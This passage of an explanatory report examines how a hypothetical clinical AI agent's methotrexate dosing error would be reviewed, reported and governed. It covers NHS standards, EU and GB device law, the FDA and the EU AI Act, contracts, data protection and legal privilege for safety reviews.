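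Leveson's objection is the stronger one when the owners of a safety case write it once, from evidence they chose. Log review weakens the objection because the manufacturer and the practice don't choose what turns up in a random sample. But this only helps if a bad result can change the decision to use the agent. The hypothetical practices could check this by comparing successive versions of their report. If reviewers have confirmed dozens of unsafe drafts and no claim, rating or control has ever changed, the report is probably a formality.

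### The review of the two standards

The standards date from 2009, according to NHS England. The 2018 versions extended them to medical devices, as NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) explains for DCB0160. Those versions predate clinical agents that use language models by several years.

Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory standards and concluded that no existing alternative could replace them. They also found gaps in the standards' scope, including AI governance, and said that monitoring after implementation needed strengthening. They considered the current compliance mechanisms insufficient and asked for better tracking and clearer consequences.

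Participants also felt that digital clinical safety work was sometimes separate from the wider work of patient safety teams. In the hypothetical practices, this could mean that the pharmacist reports the methotrexate error to the patient safety lead, who files it as a prescribing error, while the clinical safety officer leaves the hazard rated "very low".

A public consultation followed and closed on 11 September 2026. NHS England asked whether the standards cover every phase of a product's life and which requirements are missing. The only question specifically about AI-enabled technology was whether the implementation guidance should extend to it. That question was in the optional part of the form, and NHS England expects any changes to the requirements to come mainly from another part. Unless enough respondents proposed AI requirements in that other part, the guidance on AI could improve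 without any new duties being added.

NHS England says it will publish a response with its findings and its proposed approach to revising the standards. It expects that some changes, such as new templates, could come quickly and that others will take longer. A revision might also carry more legal force than the 2018 versions, to which health and care bodies must "have regard". Parliament has since created a duty to comply with information standards and allowed it to cover IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers.

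Gigiu proposes filling the gap on AI in the existing documents by adding the output of explanation tools to the hazard log and safety case at five points in a product's life. The only worked example is a simulated warning system for sepsis. For language models, Gigiu's suggested evidence includes summaries of the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. A count of unsafe drafts in a random sample is less ambitious evidence but much easier to defend.

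The hypothetical practices do not have to wait for the revision, because DCB0160 already requires a clinical risk management plan. In that plan, they can specify how many conversations reviewers will sample each month, who will measure the pharmacist's catch rate, and which results will lead them to suspend the agent.

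## What do regulators require, and who is responsible?

DCB0129 and DCB0160 require the manufacturer and the hypothetical practices to assess the methotrexate near miss, but they don't determine whether anyone must report it to a regulator. That depends mostly on medical device law. We assume for now that the agent is a medical device.

### Must anyone report a near miss?

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, defined as those that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The words "might have led" cover near misses. A draft for daily methotrexate could have killed the patient, so it would probably qualify even though the pharmacist corrected it. Great Britain's post-market surveillance regulations, in force since June 2025, use nearly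 the same definition. Both normally give the manufacturer up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it.

The American rule concerns malfunctions, which the FDA defines as failures to meet specifications or to perform as intended. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. The mere possibility of such harm does not require a report. A manufacturer that assumes a pharmacist will catch the next error too may therefore decide that harm is unlikely and report nothing. That assumption would be dangerous because other customers may have no pharmacist.

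The EU AI Act has the narrowest definition, which excludes near misses. In the wording quoted by *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a serious incident must "directly or indirectly" lead to death, serious harm to health or certain other kinds of damage.

| Rule | What the manufacturer must report | The hypothetical draft, corrected in time |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Incidents that led, might have led or might lead to serious harm | Probably reportable |
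| Great Britain's regulations | Nearly the same | Probably reportable |
| FDA malfunction rule | Malfunctions likely to cause serious harm if they recur | Reportable if harm is likely next time |
| EU AI Act | Incidents that lead to serious harm | Not reportable |

The wider duty under device law still applies to medical devices, despite the AI Act's narrower definition. According to a summary of the European Commission's draft guidance by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), device manufacturers will report harm to health under device law and only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The narrower definition matters more for high-risk health systems that are not devices.

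A manufacturer could still argue that the methotrexate draft was not an incident, because language models make some errors and the agent's instructions tell clinicians to check every draft, so the agent performed as described. That argument is weak here, since a tool that renews prescriptions should not invent a dosing frequency, but it is stronger when a pharmacist rewrites a clumsy instruction. EU and British law partly cover these lesser events through trend reporting, which requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in certain incidents that are not serious individually. A manufacturer that counts only complaints could easily miss such a rise, but regular random samples might reveal it.

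The reporting deadline also runs from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident. If the hypothetical pharmacist tells nobody and nobody searches the logs, the deadline never starts. EU device law requires manufacturers to actively gather data on their products in use, so waiting for complaints isn't enough, but it doesn't specify how many conversations anyone must read.

Deployers have fewer duties to device regulators than manufacturers do. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they don't have to report malfunctions. Physicians' offices are exempt. British clinicians can report near misses to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme, but they are not required to.

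### What the EU AI Act adds

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A medical device that uses AI generally counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may therefore not have to meet these requirements.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and must support monitoring by the manufacturer after sale and by the deployer. Manufacturers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A practice that deleted its logs after 30 days would normally break this rule. But the Act doesn't require a full trace of each conversation, so a log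 could satisfy it and still omit the search result that a reviewer needs to explain the methotrexate error.

The manufacturer must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the manufacturer "immediately", which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing. The deployer must also inform the manufacturer and the authorities, and suspend use, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health. A near miss could trigger this second duty, because it applies even if no harm has occurred.

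The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. The following dates now apply to medical systems.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must make clear to people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection |
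| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists, which include some emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The articles on monitoring and incident reporting were not formally postponed, and the version of the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps them under the general date of 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a medical device high-risk don't apply until 2028, so the articles appear to have no practical effect on medical devices before then. In the meantime, the monitoring and reporting duties in device law apply.

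The Commission can limit the duty to log and the manufacturer's duty to retain logs, but not the deployer's duty to retain them or the articles on monitoring and incident reporting. In theory, a clinic could therefore have to keep logs that the manufacturer no longer has to produce, although any limit must not reduce the overall level of protection.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date, except those intended for public authorities, are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, an agent launched in July 2028 could have its model replaced repeatedly without ever having to meet the logging rules.

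The timetable could also change again. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry body wanted medical technology to follow device law alone but did not secure this. However, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

### Tools outside device law

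Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose, which regulators judge from the manufacturer's instructions and advertising. Device law probably covers a chatbot that tells users how to change their own treatment for Parkinson's disease, but it may not cover one that offers general information about the disease.

The hypothetical agent is harder to classify. Its manufacturer could describe it as an administrative tool that copies existing prescriptions, which would suggest that device law doesn't apply, or as software that proposes a dose for a clinician to approve, which would suggest that it does. The same methotrexate error could therefore be reportable for one product and not for another that works in the same way. A regulator can reject a description that doesn't fit what the product does, but only after examining the product.

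American law excludes software for administrative support and some record-keeping from its definition of a medical device. It also excludes some decision support software for clinicians, if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. This last exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients. Joyce and colleagues describe American oversight as fragmented across several agencies, with many administrative and documentation tools outside the FDA's authority and some outside federal regulation entirely. States are adding their own laws.

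A documentation tool can cause the same harm as a device. If an AI scribe wrongly writes "methotrexate 10 mg daily" in a visit note, a clinician may later copy it into a prescription. In England, DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply to health IT whether or not it is a device, so the hazard still belongs in a hazard log. In the EU, a chatbot that is neither a device nor otherwise high-risk mainly has to meet the AI Act's transparency rules, along with consumer and data protection law. No device regulator routinely receives reports of near misses involving tools like these, and the deployer's ordinary patient-safety system may be the only place to report them.

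### Guidance from professional bodies

Two guidance documents, one American and one British, recommend more than the law requires. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance counts near misses, unsafe recommendations and declining performance as patient safety events. It also encourages hospitals to monitor AI tools after deployment and to report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so its influence will depend largely on whether accreditors start to check that hospitals follow it.

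The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises British hospital departments to list every AI device in use, decide what to monitor, collect the data, and act on problems. It also asks them to report to the MHRA, independently of the vendor, any event that "caused (or almost caused)" an injury. This includes near misses, and departments do not have to wait for the manufacturer to agree that its product was at fault.

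The College also wants one named person to be responsible for monitoring, with regular reports to the clinical director. Departments should track how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. In an illustrative example, a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits leads to a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until someone finds the cause.

The guidance covers imaging AI and explicitly excludes language-model tools. Much of it would apply to the hypothetical agent, with the pharmacist's corrections in place of the radiologist's disagreements. But a radiologist usually sees the same image as the AI, and an audit can often compare both readings with a later scan or a pathology result. Nobody at the practices routinely reads the agent's messages to patients, so an audit has no second opinion to compare them with.

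### Who holds the evidence

The Royal College of Radiologists divides the work between manufacturers, which are legally responsible for surveillance of their products, and departments, which monitor local use. The evidence is rarely split so clearly between them. The table shows who would typically hold each piece of evidence for the hypothetical agent.

| What a reviewer needs to know | Who probably holds it |
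|---|---|
| The agent's instructions, searches and drafts | The manufacturer |
| Whether the language model changed that week | The company that supplies the model |
| The pharmacist's edit and her reason for it | The practice |
| Whether the patient took the wrong dose | The practice, the pharmacy or the patient |
| Whether she went into hospital | The hospital |
| Whether the same error happened elsewhere | The manufacturer, if customers report it |

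Neither the manufacturer nor the practice can find every near miss alone. The manufacturer may count a draft for daily methotrexate as a success because it can't see the edit in the practice's record system. The practice can see the edit but may not have the search result that explains it.

The manufacturer has a clear advantage in detecting rare errors. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a particular dangerous error. The hypothetical practices would encounter it about once in five months. If the manufacturer had 50 customers of the same size, it would have about ten cases a month, enough to see a pattern within weeks. But it can recognise these cases only if it can find out which drafts were wrong.

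Under the AI Act, a deployer takes on the manufacturer's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A medical practice that rewrote a general chatbot's instructions so that it recommended doses might become the manufacturer without intending to. The original supplier would still have to cooperate, disclose known limitations, and provide documentation and technical access for testing, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

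### What a contract has to secure

Because the law leaves these gaps, the contract between the manufacturer and the deployer largely determines whether log review is possible. It must first give the deployer access to the logs. The hypothetical practices would need the complete trace of any conversation within a few days of asking for it, and a regular export from which they can draw their own random sample. If the manufacturer draws the sample, the practices can't be sure it is random. Access should also continue after the contract ends, since a patient may come to harm after the practices have changed supplier.

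The contract should also require the manufacturer to give notice before it changes the language model, the agent's instructions or the way the agent searches records. Joyce and colleagues recommend that vendors highlight version changes that may affect patient safety. For the hypothetical agent, two weeks' notice would give the practices time to run their regression set. Urgent safety fixes could go live immediately if the manufacturer gave notice the same day.

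Changes to neighbouring systems can also affect how an AI tool performs. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine update to the mammography software tripled the share of studies that an AI tool flagged for recall, to nearly half. The AI itself had not changed, and the team had to set a new threshold. In the hypothetical practices, an update to the record system could move dosing frequencies to a field that the agent doesn't search. The practices would hear about that update before the manufacturer did, so each must have a duty to notify the other of changes.

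Finally, the practices should send the manufacturer their confirmed near misses, and the manufacturer should tell them about similar errors at other sites, without identifying patients or customers. The College suggests asking suppliers whether they collate incidents from all their sites and report them to customers. The contract should state who reports to the regulator, and no confidentiality clause should stop a clinician from reporting independently.

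### Reading patients' conversations

Patients write to the hypothetical agent about their prescriptions and may mention depression, a pregnancy or a violent partner. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, anyone who reviews these conversations needs a legal basis and must meet one of the extra conditions for health data. The purposes that can meet these conditions include managing health services and ensuring the quality and safety of care. Consent is often a poor choice, because patients who refused or withdrew it would drop out of the sample and might differ from the rest.

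When the manufacturer processes conversations on the practices' instructions, it relies on their legal basis. It needs its own legal basis to use the same conversations to improve its product. Its duties under device law may provide one for safety monitoring, but they don't automatically provide one for training the next model.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus now lets manufacturers and deployers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, for example to find out whether an agent makes more errors with patients from one ethnic group. They may not pass this data to other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The permission doesn't cover a general search for wrong doses. Separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending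 the AI Act*.

Data minimisation means using only the personal data that the purpose requires. In the hypothetical practices, software could screen all 20,000 conversations while people read only 1,400 of them (7%), made up of the 1,000 flagged conversations and the random sample of 400. Reviewers would see the medication list first and open more of the record only if they needed it, for instance to check that a dose was safe for the patient's kidneys. Screening software from a different supplier may be better at finding the agent's errors, but using it gives another company access to the conversations.

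Reviewers also rarely need the patient's name. Pseudonymisation replaces it with a code, and someone else holds the key. The data remain personal data under the GDPR because whoever holds the key can identify the patient again. Patients sometimes put names and places in their messages, and software may fail to remove them.

Full anonymity would protect privacy better, but nobody could then warn a patient who is still taking methotrexate every day. The operators of the chatbot jAImes accepted this drawback when they kept users anonymous after a missed crisis. That choice is defensible for a public information service, but not for an agent that drafts prescriptions for known patients. The hypothetical practices could keep the key that links codes to patients and let the manufacturer's reviewers see only the codes. A reviewer who finds someone in possible danger would alert the practice's duty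 clinician, who would look up the patient and call the same day. The practices need to arrange this before the first review, because a reviewer may be the first person to learn that a patient is suicidal.

In the United States, the privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) let hospitals and practices use patient information for quality improvement and patient safety without asking each patient for permission. They must generally limit the information to the minimum necessary, and a vendor that handles it for them must sign an agreement to protect it. HIPAA usually doesn't cover a general chatbot that a patient uses on her own, although consumer protection law may.

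### Legal protection for reviews

If a reviewer at an American hospital writes that "we knew the agent invented frequencies", a lawyer for a patient who is later injured may try to use that statement as evidence. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals and clinicians share such reviews with federally listed patient safety organisations. Material that they prepare and handle as the Act requires is confidential, and courts generally can't order its release.

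The protection doesn't cover original records. An agent's audit log exists whether or not anyone reviews it, so a court can probably still obtain the log, though the reviewers' discussion of it may be protected. A hospital can't use the Act to withhold information that it must report under other laws. From the start, the hospital should therefore keep the log, the mandatory reports and the protected analysis separate.

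Confidentiality can make it harder to share findings with the manufacturer. The rules allow a hospital to disclose protected material about an FDA-regulated product to a company that must report to the FDA. That exception doesn't cover a documentation tool outside the FDA's authority. For such a tool, the hospital could still send the manufacturer the facts from the log, subject to privacy law, but would need another permitted way to share its protected analysis. Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers to consider safe harbours, or other protection from liability, for organisations that share what they learn about AI safety.
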